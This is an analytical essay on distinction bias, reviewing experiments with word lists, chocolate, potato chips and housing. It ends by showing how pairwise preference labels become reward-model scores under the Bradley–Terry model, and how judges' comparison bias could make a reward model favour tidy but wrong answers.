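An estimate three times its standard error is unlikely to be due to chance. For negative words, *E* is 0.69, and its standard error is about 0.4 if those ratings varied as much as the others. That puts *E* about 1.7 standard errors from zero, a little short of the usual threshold of about 2. So the original experiment gives fairly good evidence that people overpredicted the effect of extra positive words, but only suggestive evidence that they did so for negative words.

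So it isn't very surprising that the result failed to replicate. Anvari and colleagues had participants copy and paste the words rather than just read them. Those who compared the tasks didn't consistently overpredict the difference between 10 and 25 words. Based on both sets of results, Anvari and colleagues described the support for distinction bias as mixed.

The change of task might explain the result. Copying and pasting is a chore, so a longer list of positive words is also more work, and someone comparing the two lists might reasonably expect the added pleasure and work to cancel out. MTurk workers may also be so used to copying and pasting that they can judge the task well without a comparison, in which case the theory predicts no bias. Both explanations are guesses, and the second resembles the habit of changing the reference point after seeing the results.

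Even a perfect replication would have provided little evidence about important decisions, because reading negative words was barely unpleasant. It left people at about 4.6 on a scale whose midpoint is 5, so there wasn't much to mispredict.

### A bad memory and a large chocolate

The chocolate experiment is more impressive because people had to choose, and many of them chose badly. The participants were 243 students at a university on the east coast of China. The failure option was to recall a failure and write briefly about it while eating a 15-gram Dove chocolate. The success option was to write about a success while eating a 5-gram chocolate. Nobody could save the chocolate for later. Hsee and Zhang picked these options because the memories differ in quality, one being pleasant and the other unpleasant, while the chocolates differ only in size.

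One group of students saw both options, chose one and then went through with it. Another group saw both and chose for students they didn't know. Hsee and Zhang told this second group to pick the option that would make those students happiest, and added that the students would never learn of the other option. Two further groups each received one option without a choice, and the second group should have been trying to predict how these students would feel. All of them rated their feelings from −4 (extremely unhappy) to +4 (extremely happy).

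In both groups of choosers, 65% picked the failure option. But students who received the failure option without choosing it rated their overall experience −0.71 on average, while those who received the success option rated theirs 2.41. Most people who were trying to make a stranger happy therefore picked the option that left strangers 3.12 points less happy, on a scale that spanned 8 points.

Both groups of choosers also predicted the effects of the memories and the chocolates separately, and the people who had the experiences rated each part afterwards.

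| | Predicted by people choosing for others | Experienced by people given one option | Predicted by people choosing for themselves | Experienced by the same people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling a success | 2.13 | 2.29 | 2.17 | 2.56 |
| Recalling a failure | −0.58 | −2.23 | −0.96 | −1.29 |
| Large chocolate | 2.67 | 1.65 | 2.31 | 1.75 |
| Small chocolate | 0.47 | 1.94 | 1.02 | 1.11 |

People choosing for others expected the large chocolate to give 2.20 points more pleasure than the small one, but those who ate the large one liked it slightly less than those who ate the small one, so *E* is 2.49. Much of this error came from underrating the small chocolate. Five grams looks like a poor reward next to a chocolate three times the size, but people who had only the small one enjoyed it.

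The people choosing for others also underestimated how unhappy it would make someone to write about a failure, a mistake that gets less attention. They expected the two memories to differ by 2.71 points, but the actual difference was 4.52. This error of 1.81 points was about three times its standard error, and it contributed to the bad choices nearly as much as the exaggerated value of the large chocolate did. It conflicts with Hsee and Zhang's conclusion that people are rather accurate about the difference between something good and something bad.

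The theory allows for underprediction, but underprediction is hard to explain if people were just spacing out their answers, since that should have exaggerated the difference between the memories as well. The spacing objection also doesn't apply to people's choices, because choosing an option doesn't involve a scale.

### Did comparison cause the bad choices?

In this experiment the large chocolate always came with the bad memory. Eating while writing about a failure may be less enjoyable than eating while writing about a success, even for someone who tries to rate only the chocolate. The people making predictions may have imagined the chocolate on its own. If so, the large chocolate might give more pleasure than the small one, and the ratings would not show it.

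This would explain the whole overprediction only if the memories shifted the chocolate ratings by about 2.5 points. A shift that large isn't absurd, since the memories changed people's ratings of the tasks by 4.5 points. Hsee and Zhang could have tested this by adding the two missing combinations, a success with a large chocolate and a failure with a small one.

The overall ratings don't have this weakness. Whatever each part contributed, people were much less happy with the failure option, yet most choosers picked it. But the reason for their mistake becomes uncertain. If a bad memory spoils chocolate, the choosers went wrong partly because they didn't foresee how the two parts would combine, and the flat separate-evaluation curve for chocolate would explain less of the mistake.

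Better evidence that comparison was somehow involved comes from the students who knew of only one option. Just before starting, they predicted how they would feel overall. Those with the failure option predicted −0.65 and those with the success option predicted 2.52, both within about a tenth of a point of what they later reported. They hadn't yet written anything or eaten any chocolate, so experience can't explain why their forecasts were so much more accurate than the choosers'. Like the control groups' results in the word experiment, these forecasts suggest that people can predict such feelings well as long as they aren't comparing options.

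Hsee and Zhang also tested whether the choosers knew that the success option was more pleasant but picked the other for a different reason, such as a belief that more chocolate is better value. They asked 33 more people to predict which option would make other participants happier, without choosing one themselves. Of these, 66% named the failure option, almost the same proportion as had chosen it. This suggests that people mispredicted which option would be more pleasant, at least when judging for others.

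This extra group is small. If opinion were evenly divided, a majority that large in either direction would occur by chance about 8% of the time. The group's members were also predicting other people's feelings, while the accurate forecasters were predicting their own. That difference may not matter much, since people chose the failure option equally often for themselves and for others.

In a footnote, Hsee and Zhang also consider that most people might slightly prefer the failure option while a few strongly prefer the success option. Most people would then be right to choose the failure option, even though average happiness would be higher with the success option. Hsee and Zhang reply that there is no reason to expect this pattern and that it wouldn't explain why people mispredicted the effect of the chocolates.

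The size of the average difference makes the reply much stronger. If 65% of people would truly be at least as happy with the failure option, the whole average difference of 3.12 points has to come from the other 35%. They would have to be, on average, 3.12 ÷ 0.35 ≈ 8.9 points happier with the success option, which is impossible on a scale that spans 8 points. Allowing for sampling error lowers the figure to about 6.5, but more than a third of students would still have to move from near the unhappy end of the scale to near the happy end depending on which option they get.

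### Choosing for oneself

The results for the students who chose for themselves seem to follow the same pattern. Those who picked the failure option rated their overall experience at 0.09 on average, and those who picked the success option rated theirs at 2.61. Hsee and Zhang find this particularly noteworthy because the majority picked the failure option and ended up less happy than the minority.

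But these students chose their own option, so the two groups may have differed to begin with. Someone who can't readily think of a success, or who is having a bad week, may be more likely to pick the failure option and might have been less happy with either. One group's lower happiness therefore doesn't show that its members would have been happier with the other option.

In *Bolstering*, Brown and Feinberg explain how this kind of selection can mislead. They cite an experiment in which people who chose songs from a set of six enjoyed them less than people who chose from only their three favourites. The people with six songs had more often picked songs they already liked less, so the result doesn't show that a larger set reduces enjoyment.

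Brown and Feinberg also ran an experiment with 114 students that bears on what people feel after choosing. The students rated and ranked ten kinds of candy. More than half an hour later, they were offered the candies they had ranked third and fifth. Some chose freely between the two, and others received a note telling them which to eat. The experimenter then took the other candy away from some students and left it in view for others, and all of them ate and rated the one they had.

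Among students who freely chose the candy they had ranked lower, ratings rose by an average of 2.67 points on an 11-point scale if the other candy was gone, but by only 0.29 points if it was still there. The pattern was different for students who didn't choose, and with 114 people in eight groups, the details may not be reliable. Still, the experiment casts some doubt on Hsee and Zhang's suggestion that people naturally evaluate an experience on its own. Whether people keep comparing while they eat may depend on whether they can see the alternative.

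The chocolate ratings of students who chose for themselves fit this. These students expected the large chocolate to be 1.29 points better than the small one, and rated it 0.64 points better when they ate it. Hsee and Zhang suggest that they noticed the size because they had seen both chocolates, or because their predictions influenced what they felt. The difference between the predicted and experienced gaps, *E*, is only 0.65, and its standard error is about as large (ignoring any link between a person's prediction and later rating). So the experiment doesn't establish that students who chose for themselves overpredicted the pleasure of the large chocolate.

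Their choices are also hard to explain from their predictions. On average, these students expected the large chocolate to add 1.29 points and the bad memory to subtract 3.13. Together, these predictions favour the success option by 1.84 points, yet 65% chose the other one. A strong preference among the 35% who chose the success option could have produced this average, but if everyone chose the option they predicted would be better, that group must have favoured it by more than 5 points on average. The people choosing for others show a similar mismatch, but it is only half a point, and a modest preference among the minority would explain it.

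Adding the pleasure from the chocolate to the pleasure from the memory may be the wrong way to combine them, since people's overall ratings afterwards weren't simple sums. But the students choosing for themselves would have had to count a point of pleasure from the chocolate about 2.4 times as heavily as a point from the memory for the failure option to look better on average. That looks more like a decision to take the bigger chocolate regardless of the forecast, as most people did with the chocolate shaped like a cockroach, than like a bad forecast.

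Just before starting, the students who had chosen the failure option predicted an overall experience of 0.24, and those who had chosen the success option predicted 2.44. The first group expected the option they had just picked to leave them feeling roughly neutral. Perhaps comparison had misled them and they saw the option more clearly once they faced it alone, as Hsee and Zhang would say. Or perhaps they had known all along how it would feel and wanted the chocolate anyway. The 33 people who made an overall prediction were thinking about others, so we can't use their answers to decide between these explanations for people choosing for themselves.

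### Noises and pictures

Hsee and Zhang briefly describe another experiment that uses unpleasant experiences instead of chocolate. Participants could listen to a steady noise at 72 decibels while looking at a picture of an ugly adult, or to the same kind of noise at 78 decibels while looking at a picture of a cute baby. Choosers preferred the quieter noise with the ugly adult, both for themselves and for others. People who experienced one of the two options were happier with the louder noise and the baby, whether or not they had chosen that option.

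The choosers saw and heard samples of both episodes before deciding, so ignorance of the options is a less likely explanation for their choices than for those of the students who had only looked at the chocolates. The experiment also shows the pattern when the difference is between two unpleasant things (noises) rather than two pleasant ones (chocolates). But the louder noise always came with the cuter picture, and a cute baby may make noise easier to bear, just as a bad memory may spoil chocolate. Hsee and Zhang report only the direction of these results, not the size of the effects, and cite an unpublished manuscript for the rest.

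### Imagined outcomes and real ones

The evidence is good for imagined outcomes. When scenarios differ in degree, people who compare several of them give answers that are much further apart than those of people who each consider just one. A large replication found the same effect, though some of it may come from how people use rating scales. The evidence is weaker for real experience. The replication of the word experiment didn't find the pattern consistently, and the strongest evidence comes from one experiment with chocolate that Anvari and colleagues didn't repeat.

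That experiment would be inexpensive to repeat and improve. Researchers could give each of four groups one combination of memory and chocolate, pairing each size of chocolate equally often with a success and a failure. Another group would see all four combinations and predict how people who knew of only one would feel. If the large chocolate made people no happier than the small one with either memory, but those who compared still expected it to, the researchers would have shown distinction bias in a real experience, though one lasting only a few minutes.

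## Evidence from consumption, housing and income

Eating a chocolate takes a few minutes, but people live with a home or a salary for years, and over that time a forecast can prove wrong for reasons other than comparison. People adapt to the home, events they left out of the forecast take up their attention, or the home turns out to have thin walls that nobody noticed at the viewing. Real-life evidence therefore supports distinction bias only if it separates the effect of comparing options from these other causes, and very little of it does.

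### The dormitory lottery

Elizabeth Dunn, Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert (2003) studied college students who were assigned dormitories by lottery. The students predicted how happy they would be overall a year later, from 1 (unhappy) to 7 (happy), if they got a desirable dormitory or an undesirable one. They expected a large difference, but a year later the two groups were almost equally happy (summarised in Wilson and Gilbert, 2005, *Affective Forecasting*).

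The lottery is a strength because chance decided who lived where, so the two groups should have been alike at the start. In the chocolate experiment, by contrast, students who picked the failure option for themselves may have been less happy to begin with.

The situation also resembles the one in Hsee and Zhang's theory, since a student thinks about both kinds of dormitory beforehand and then lives in only one. But to show that comparison caused the misprediction, the researchers would have needed a second group of students to predict their happiness in one dormitory without considering any other, like the people in the word experiment who heard about a single list. If those students had also expected their dormitory to matter a great deal, comparison wouldn't be the cause.

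Wilson and Gilbert themselves attribute the misprediction to the impact bias. A student who imagines a year in an ugly building thinks about the building and not about deadlines, friends or football. People also make the best of bad outcomes without expecting to, especially when they can't undo them. Wilson and Gilbert give the example of someone who buys a sweater from a shop that doesn't accept returns, and so has more reason to grow fond of it than someone who could take it back. A student stuck in a dormitory for the year has a similar reason to grow fond of it.

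The result also fits poorly with Hsee and Zhang's rule about which differences people exaggerate. A desirable dormitory and an undesirable one presumably lie on opposite sides of what students consider normal, so the difference between them is qualitative, and people aren't supposed to overpredict qualitative differences. The rule allows exceptions when two options are very far apart, but it's simpler to suppose that something other than distinction bias caused the result.

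A simulated dating game supports the same conclusion. *Affective Forecasting* (Wilson and Gilbert, 2003), an earlier and longer review with the same title, describes a study in which college students competed with another student of their own sex for a hypothetical date. Some predicted their mood if they won or lost, while others won or lost at random and then rated their mood. The difference between winning and losing is clearly qualitative, and every forecaster correctly expected to feel better after winning, but forecasters overestimated both how good winning would feel and how bad losing would feel.

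In another version, forecasters predicted how they would feel if they lost and chose how much of a supposedly mood-lifting herbal drug they would want afterwards. They chose a higher dose than people who had actually lost. The forecasters overestimated how bad one outcome would be, an error people could make without comparing that outcome to anything.

Ignorance might also explain the students' errors, since many of them had presumably never lived in either kind of dormitory. Mathony and Messerli (2022), in *Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting*, offer indirect evidence that ignorance isn't the main problem. They pooled studies of predicted happiness and compared forecasts for life-changing experiences that people can't really know in advance, such as a serious disease, with forecasts for ordinary ones, such as a football game. The two sets of forecasts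 were about equally inaccurate. If errors came mainly from not knowing what something is like, forecasts for the life-changing experiences should have been worse. However, Mathony and Messerli have to make the strong assumption that the two kinds of event don't differ systematically in any other way.

### Happy about what?

The students in the dormitory study may also have predicted one thing and reported another. In *Accuracy and Artifact* (2012), Levine, Lench and colleagues raise this objection to much of the research on predicted feelings. Researchers typically ask people to imagine an event and predict how happy they will be in general some time afterwards. When that time comes, the researchers ask how happy they are in general, without mentioning the event. The two questions use the same words, but people who have just imagined the event may take the first to mean "How will you feel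 about it?"

Levine and colleagues tested this during the 2008 US presidential election. Three weeks before the election, they asked undergraduates to imagine first that Barack Obama had won and then that John McCain had. Half predicted how happy they would feel in general, and half how happy they would feel about the result. One to three days after the election, half of each group rated their general happiness with no mention of politics, and the other half rated their happiness about Obama's victory. The analysis covered the 394 students who had clearly preferred one candidate.

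Students who both predicted and reported their feelings about the election result were accurate. Students overestimated the effect of the result when they predicted their general happiness and later reported it with no reminder of the election. In a separate study, Levine and colleagues asked people how they had interpreted the general question, and most had taken it to mean how they would feel while thinking about the event. A clearer question reduced the overestimation but didn't remove it.

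General happiness and feelings about an event can differ greatly. Levine and colleagues cite a study in which people recorded their feelings in electronic diaries before and after the attacks of 11 September 2001. A few months after the attacks, their everyday feelings were no different from before, but when asked about the attacks they reported intense anxiety, sadness and anger.

Suppose a student predicts a 3 for the undesirable dormitory, meaning that she will dislike living there. A year later she rates her life in general at 5, because she has good friends and her courses are going well. She may still dislike the dormitory as much as she expected, but her prediction would count as a 2-point error in the published comparison.

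The dormitory study measured how happy students were with their lives overall. This limitation matters more for distinction bias than for the impact bias, because distinction bias is about how good an option feels to the person who has it. The students were equally happy overall, which is useful to know for anyone worried about a housing lottery, but they may not have been equally satisfied with their rooms.

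Wilson and Gilbert (2013), in *The impact bias is alive and well*, replied mainly to a meta-analysis by Levine and colleagues. They objected that it left out many studies that contradicted its conclusion, classified studies badly, miscoded some of them, and merged experimental conditions designed to have opposite effects. Levine, Lench and colleagues answered in *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive* that they had made the exclusions and corrections Wilson and Gilbert wanted and still found the same pattern. Forecasts were more accurate when people reported their feelings about the event, or reported their feelings immediately after it, than when they reported their general feelings later.

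Larger studies have since partly supported both sides. *When and Why People Misestimate Future Feelings* (Lench, Levine and colleagues, 2019) followed 643 students who received midterm grades and 706 Americans after the 2016 election. People were better at predicting how strongly they would feel about the event than how often they would feel that way or how it would affect their mood. They overestimated the effect on their mood more as time passed. So people do exaggerate how much an event will change their lives, as Wilson and Gilbert maintain, but they have a fair idea of how they will feel when they think about it. The researchers were mostly from Levine's side of the debate, though they posted their hypotheses beforehand.

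The objection mostly doesn't apply to Hsee and Zhang's experiments with word lists and chocolate, because people rated their experience right after the task. It also applies less to the dating game than to the dormitory study, since the losers rated their mood soon after losing. Choosing a drug dose doesn't depend on how anyone interprets a question about happiness.

### Potato chips next to chocolate

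Food experiments avoid most of these difficulties. Everyone knows what potato chips taste like, the experiment is too short for people to adapt to them, and a researcher can ask how much people enjoy the chips rather than how satisfied they are with their lives. *Consuming experience* (Morewedge, Gilbert and colleagues, 2010) used potato chips to study whether people enjoying one thing compare it with another as much as they expect to.

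In each of five experiments, some Harvard students ate potato chips and rated how much they enjoyed them, while others only imagined eating the chips and predicted their enjoyment. Students in both groups also had either a better food, usually chocolate, or a worse one, usually sardines, to compare the chips with. They gave their ratings by marking a 143-millimetre line. The table shows how many millimetres higher the average rating was with the worse food than with the better one.

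| The other food | Predicted effect | Experienced effect |
|---|---|---|
| Chocolate or sardines before the chips (45 students) | 40.8 | −2.5 |
| Chocolate or sardines after the chips (31 students) | 53.0 | 11.7 |
| Better or worse foods in a corner of the room (45 students) | 34.0 | −10.0 |
| Chocolate or sardines before the chips, repeated | 26.8 | −2.1 |
| Gourmet or generic chips before the chips | 3.2 | 23.9 |
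| Chocolate or sardines on the table, one chip every 15 seconds | 37.2 | −11.3 |
| Chocolate or sardines on the table, one chip every 45 seconds | 25.9 | 32.3 |

The fourth and fifth rows come from one experiment with 119 students, and the last two from one with 98.

Students who imagined eating the chips predicted that chocolate would make them less enjoyable and sardines would make them more enjoyable. Among students who ate the chips at a normal pace, neither food reliably changed enjoyment. The second and third experiments ruled out some other explanations. Chocolate might change the taste of a chip eaten after it, so in the second experiment students ate the chips first. People who rate two foods might spread their ratings out, so in the third experiment nobody rated or mentioned the foods in the corner.

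Morewedge and colleagues attribute the result to attention. Comparing chips with chocolate requires keeping both in mind, and eating takes up some of the attention needed to do that. Imagining eating takes up less, so forecasters have more attention left for the comparison and don't realise that they will have less when they eat.

The last two rows are the best evidence for this explanation. Students normally ate about one chip every 15 seconds. When a bell made them wait 45 seconds between chips, they enjoyed the chips more next to sardines than next to chocolate, much as forecasters expected. The other foods were on the table in both conditions, so the slower pace changed only how much time the students had to think about them.

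In the experiment with two brands of chips, however, people underestimated how much comparison would affect them. One chip is easy to compare with another, and students rated their enjoyment of the test chips about 24 millimetres higher after a generic brand than after a gourmet one. Forecasters had expected almost no difference. Shoppers mostly compare similar things, such as two televisions or two pairs of loudspeakers, so this experiment may be closer to ordinary shopping than the one with sardines.

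The statistics deserve some caution. Each experiment depends on showing that the other food affected forecasters and eaters differently. In all five, the probability of getting such a result by chance was between 2.6% and about 5%, close to the usual threshold of 5%. If the effects were large and the samples big enough to detect them reliably, at least some of those probabilities should have been far smaller. The finding that forecasters expect a contrast with chocolate or sardines is solid because it appeared every time. The evidence that eaters don't experience this contrast comes from small groups, although the five effects measured when people ate at a normal pace and the other food was dissimilar average about −3 millimetres, which doesn't suggest an undetected contrast.

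These experiments support one of Hsee and Zhang's assumptions, that people who are using something are usually close to separate evaluation. Apparently this can be true even with chocolate on the table. But the experiments don't measure distinction bias. Everyone judged the same chips, and nobody predicted how much more a person would enjoy chocolate than chips. The chip eaters also hadn't chosen to give anything up. In the last experiment, the experimenter "decided" which food they would get by tossing a two-headed coin. In Brown and Feinberg's candy experiment, where some students did choose, leaving the rejected candy in view seemed to matter. Perhaps people keep thinking about an alternative when they are responsible for not having it.

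The attention explanation also supports Hsee and Zhang less than it seems to. Morewedge and colleagues acknowledge that eating may take up more attention than having an income or a home does. Having a salary takes up hardly any. Someone earning $60,000 has years in which to remember the $70,000 offer or hear what a colleague earns, and in that respect is more like the slow eaters than the normal ones. If people return to comparing whenever their attention is free, a salary is among the things they are least likely to evaluate entirely on its own, although it is Hsee and Zhang's opening example.

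### What people remember about contrast

Novemsky and Ratner (2003), in *The Time Course and Impact of Consumers' Erroneous Beliefs about Hedonic Contrast*, found that people's memories partly explain why they don't learn from so often expecting contrasts that never occur. They ran four experiments on the belief that an experience is more enjoyable after a worse one. As Morewedge and colleagues describe the procedure, people ate jellybeans in order from good to neutral to bad or from bad to neutral to good. People expected the order to affect their enjoyment of the neutral jellybean much more than it did.

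Shortly afterwards, people correctly remembered that there had been no contrast, but after a long delay they recalled one. It seems that once their memory of the taste had faded, they relied on their theory of how tastes work instead, and that theory then shaped what they expected the next time.

Experiments with jellybeans, like those with chips, rule out slow adaptation and everyday distractions as explanations for the error. The first experiments do not rule out that people misjudged how flavours such as licorice and green apple would mix, which is why Morewedge and colleagues reversed the order of their foods. As with the chips, people misjudged how one experience would affect another, not how much the two experiences would differ.

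The finding about memory also suggests that it is safer to measure satisfaction during an experience or just after it. People asked long afterward how much they enjoyed something may report what they had expected to feel. Forecasts would then look more accurate than they were, and researchers could miss a real distinction bias.

### Numbers on the box

Shoppers often compare products by specifications that mean little on their own, such as the number of megapixels in a camera. In *Hedonomics*, Tu and Hsee (2018) give the example of high-resolution televisions, whose size matters more to a buyer who sees several sets than to one who sees only one.

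*Specification Seeking* (Hsee, Yang and colleagues, 2009) reports five studies of how numerical specifications influence people who can see or feel the products for themselves. One study used two versions of the same photograph, one more vivid and the other sharper. According to the trade publication PCR, in *Study: Consumers confused over tech specs*, 25% of students at a Chinese university preferred the sharper picture. The share was 75% among students who were told that its camera had more megapixels, and a little over half when the same advantage was expressed as a figure based on the sensor's diagonal.

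A buyer might learn something about a camera from its megapixel count that one photograph can't show, so those students weren't necessarily being foolish. Another experiment, described in Time's *Swaying Shoppers*, rules out that explanation. People chose between a softer towel and a better-looking one, and 57% took the softer one. Another group first drew a circle for each towel, larger for the softer towel, and estimated the area of each circle. In this group, 83% then took the softer towel. They couldn't have learned anything new from the numbers, which came from their own sense of touch.

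Everyone in these experiments was in joint evaluation, whether or not they saw numbers. The change in their choices therefore shows how numbers affect comparisons, but doesn't test how comparing options affects forecasts. People might choose the towel with the bigger number because they think they will enjoy it more, which would be close to distinction bias, or because a number feels like a proper reason, which would be lay rationalism. Hsee and colleagues found that specifications affected people's choices more than their liking for the products, which favours lay rationalism. Nobody used both kinds of towel at home, so the experiments can't show which choice was mistaken.

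### Homes, heating and pay

Adaptation is the main alternative to distinction bias as an explanation for why people mispredict their satisfaction with outcomes that last for years. Galiani and colleagues measured adaptation in a field experiment that provided better housing to extremely poor people in several countries. After sixteen months, the recipients were substantially more satisfied with their lives. About eight months later, 60% of that gain had disappeared.

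If the recipients had predicted at the start how much the new house would benefit them two years later, they might well have overestimated it. But the error would have come from expecting the early improvement to last, which doesn't require comparing two houses.

Measuring happiness over time could separate the two explanations. According to Hsee and Zhang, someone who has only ever known about the larger of two decent houses should be hardly any happier in it than someone in the smaller one, even in the first week. If adaptation is responsible, the person in the larger house should be clearly happier at first, and the gap should then close. Researchers can't tell these patterns apart from a single measurement after a year, as in the dormitory study.

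A study of home buyers comes closer to testing prediction. According to the University of Basel, researchers used survey answers in which people rated their current happiness from 0 to 10 and predicted their rating in five years. Buying a home made people happier, but by less than they expected, and concern with status inflated their optimism. The researchers used predictions made between three months before the move and a year after it so that people would know what their new home was like, which makes ignorance of the home an unlikely explanation for the error.

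Comparison between houses is a less likely explanation for the buyers' wrong predictions, because some buyers had already moved in when they made them and were no longer choosing between properties. They might still have been comparing the new home with the old one, but the researchers attribute the errors to buyers who cared most about outward goals, such as status, and misjudged their own preferences. Levine's objection is weaker here than usual because, as the university describes it, the survey asked people to predict their happiness in five years' time, not to imagine owning a house and then predict how happy they would be.

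Some differences between homes do seem to keep mattering. Chicago Booth's *Looking for a Deal on Happiness?* describes interviews in which Hsee and other researchers asked residents of 31 Chinese cities about the winter temperature of their homes and the value of their jewellery. People in warmer rooms were happier with the temperature, both within and between cities, but happiness with jewellery depended heavily on context.

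The theory of evaluability predicts something like this, because a person can tell that a room is cold without visiting anyone else's. Comparing homes therefore shouldn't greatly exaggerate the value of a warmer one. Jewellery is harder to judge alone, but if its owners see what other people wear, differences would still matter to them after the purchase, and a buyer who expected to care about those differences would be right. The interviews can't establish the causes, since people with warm rooms or expensive jewellery may differ from their neighbours in many other ways.

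The evidence on income has the same weakness. Aknin, Norton and Dunn (2009), in *From wealth to well-being?*, asked people with high, middling and low incomes how happy they were and how happy they thought other people were. Richer people tended to be somewhat happier, but the difference was smaller than people guessed. Distinction bias could explain this, because the forecasters had a range of incomes in mind while each person they were judging had only one.

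But other errors would produce the same result. Forecasters may think about money and forget health, family and work, or forget that people get used to what they earn. They may also be wrong about who is poor and what poor people's lives are like. And the link between income and happiness alone doesn't measure the effect of money, since happy people may earn more, or illness may make people both poor and unhappy. To isolate the effect of comparison, researchers would need some forecasters to consider a single income without thinking about others.

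Employees can also make comparisons that Hsee and Zhang's example leaves out. Tu and Hsee cite data on British employees, who were happier and more satisfied with their jobs after a pay rise, whatever the level of their salary. Last year's pay seems to serve as a reference point, and colleagues' pay may be another. Morewedge and colleagues mention a choice between earning $45,000 while everyone else earns $40,000 and earning $50,000 while everyone else earns $55,000. A sizeable number of people choose the lower salary. That could be a good decision if they will think about their colleagues' pay every month, but if they will soon stop noticing it, they have given up $5,000 a year with no benefit.

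Commuting raises similar problems. Hsee and Zhang's theory implies that many people who pass up a smaller house near work for a larger one far away will regret it. A survey showing that people with long drives are less satisfied than people who walk would not be enough to confirm this, because the drivers may have less money, more children or worse jobs. Some may also have known they would hate the drive and accepted it for a school. Even if the drive itself makes them unhappy, calling the purchase a mischoice requires knowing what they expected from the house and the drive, and how satisfied they would have been in the smaller house.

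## How pairwise labels become training rewards

AI developers collect comparisons between answers in bulk and use them to train a reward model that can score any answer. For Llama 2, for example, Meta collected more than 1.4 million comparisons, according to its report *Llama 2* (2023). Turning comparisons into scores can misrepresent what people value even if the judges are unbiased, and distinction bias can make this worse.

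### From votes to scores

The Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, gives each answer a strength, which is a positive number. The probability that a judge picks answer A over answer B is A's strength divided by the sum of both strengths, so an answer three times as strong as its rival wins three times out of four. Developers write each strength as exp(r), where the reward r can be any number, positive or negative. The probability then becomes

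P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

Only the gap between the rewards matters, since adding 10 to both changes nothing. If *p* is the share of judges who pick A, solving for the gap gives

r_A − r_B = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

A gap of 0 means judges split evenly, a gap of 1 means 73% of them pick A, and a gap of 3 means 95% do.

A reward model reaches these gaps through many small adjustments. Let P be its current estimate of the probability that a judge picks A. Each vote for A raises the gap in proportion to 1 − P, and each vote for B lowers it in proportion to P. These adjustments balance when P equals A's share of the votes. If A gets 90% of the votes, the gap settles at ln 9, or about 2.20.

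However, most pairs get only one vote. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, point out that one vote isn't enough to tell what share of judges would agree with it, so the reward model has to generalise from similar pairs. If the tidier answer wins in nine out of ten pairs that differ only in tidiness, the model can learn a reward gap of about 2.20 for tidiness.

If a reward model instead memorised each pair, it would treat a single vote as a 100% share, for which the formula gives an infinite gap. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes a common failure of this kind, in which predicted probabilities approach 1 and gaps grow too large. Lambert reports that developers usually train a reward model on each label only once, to avoid overfitting.

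### A tidy wrong answer

The gap measures how consistently judges pick A, not how much better A is. Whitfill and Slocum give the example of two improvements that almost every judge would prefer: correcting an obvious spelling mistake and replacing dangerous medical advice with accurate advice. The formula gives both the same large gap because judges agree about them equally often.

*AnyRank* (2026) shows with a constructed example that more data doesn't solve this problem. One system is equally likely to score 0.8 or 0.9 on each attempt, for an average of 0.85. Another scores 1 on 70% of attempts and 0 on the rest, for an average of 0.7. The second system wins 70% of comparisons by 0.1 or 0.2 and loses the rest by 0.8 or 0.9. The Bradley–Terry model counts wins and ignores their margins, so it ranks the second system first, however many comparisons there are.

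The same thing can happen when answers differ in more than one way. In an invented example, 90% of judges prefer the tidier of two answers that differ only in formatting, which gives a gap of ln 9, or 2.20. When two answers differ only in correctness, 80% of judges notice the error and prefer the correct answer, while the rest miss it and happen to prefer the wrong one, which gives a gap of ln 4, or 1.39.

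Suppose also that an answer's reward is the sum of a formatting score and a correctness score. A tidy wrong answer then scores 2.20 − 1.39 = 0.81 more than a plain correct one, and the formula predicts that 69% of judges would prefer the wrong answer. The prediction would be the same even if every judge thought correctness mattered far more than formatting, because a judge who barely cares about formatting casts the same vote as one who cares a great deal.

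This result depends on adding the two parts. A reward model scores the whole answer and doesn't have to add the parts, so it could learn that tidiness is worth little when the answer is wrong. To learn that from labels, it needs pairs in which a tidy wrong answer loses to a plain correct one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that if the losing answers are all obviously bad, the labels may teach preferences about format but not subtle truthfulness. Even with pairs of the right kind, some judges who miss an error when both answers are equally tidy will presumably also miss it when the wrong answer is tidier.

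### How distinction bias adds to the error

Nothing in the example requires distinction bias. To see what the bias would add, suppose that judges comparing two answers see an average difference in quality of *d*, but individual judgments vary randomly around it. If *v* measures how much they vary, and the variation has the bell-like shape that the Bradley–Terry model assumes, the reward model learns a gap of

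*d* / *v*.

The gap is large if judges see a big difference. Dividing by *v* also makes it large if they see a small difference and nearly all agree about it.

Distinction bias affects *d*, the difference judges see between two options. If that difference exceeds the one users experience by *E*, the reward gap becomes (experienced difference + *E*) / *v*, where *v* measures how much judges vary. The same exaggeration therefore adds more to the reward gap when judges vary less.

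These invented numbers lead to roughly the same gaps as before.

| | Tidier formatting | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Difference users experience | 0.55 | 2.8 |
| Difference judges see while comparing | 1.1 | 2.8 |
| Variation between judgments, *v* | 0.5 | 2 |
| Gap without distinction bias | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Gap with distinction bias | 2.2 | 1.4 |

Correctness matters about five times as much to users as formatting. Without distinction bias, the reward model greatly underrates correctness but still ranks the plain correct answer first, by 1.4 to 1.1. It would also rank the correct answer first if judges exaggerated the formatting difference but varied equally in their judgments of correctness and formatting. When judges exaggerate the formatting difference and also vary unequally, the model ranks the tidy wrong answer first.

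The errors may well occur together. Judges can see at a glance which of two answers is tidier, so placing the answers side by side could both exaggerate the difference in tidiness and make judges agree more about it. Some judges won't check facts, because that takes effort.

But comparison can also reveal errors. If two answers give different dates for the same battle, a judge knows that at least one is wrong, while a user who sees only one answer might never suspect it. The user would still be better off with the right date, so experienced satisfaction is a poor standard for such cases, as it was for the pension contribution.

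If two answers differ only in tidiness, a reward model that doubles the difference still ranks the tidier one higher. As with the two job offers, exaggerating differences can change the ranking only when one answer is better on one attribute but worse on another, and the model exaggerates one difference more than the other.

### What training does with the gap

When developers train a language model to earn higher rewards, they usually subtract a penalty for departing from the model they started with. Without it, the model might learn to give strange answers that the reward model happens to score highly. A smaller penalty weight, β, allows a larger departure.

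Lambert derives the best possible result of this training. The trained model gives each answer with a probability equal to the starting probability multiplied by exp(r/β), rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to 1. The rescaling cancels out in the ratio of two answers' probabilities, so

new odds of A over B = old odds × exp(gap/β).

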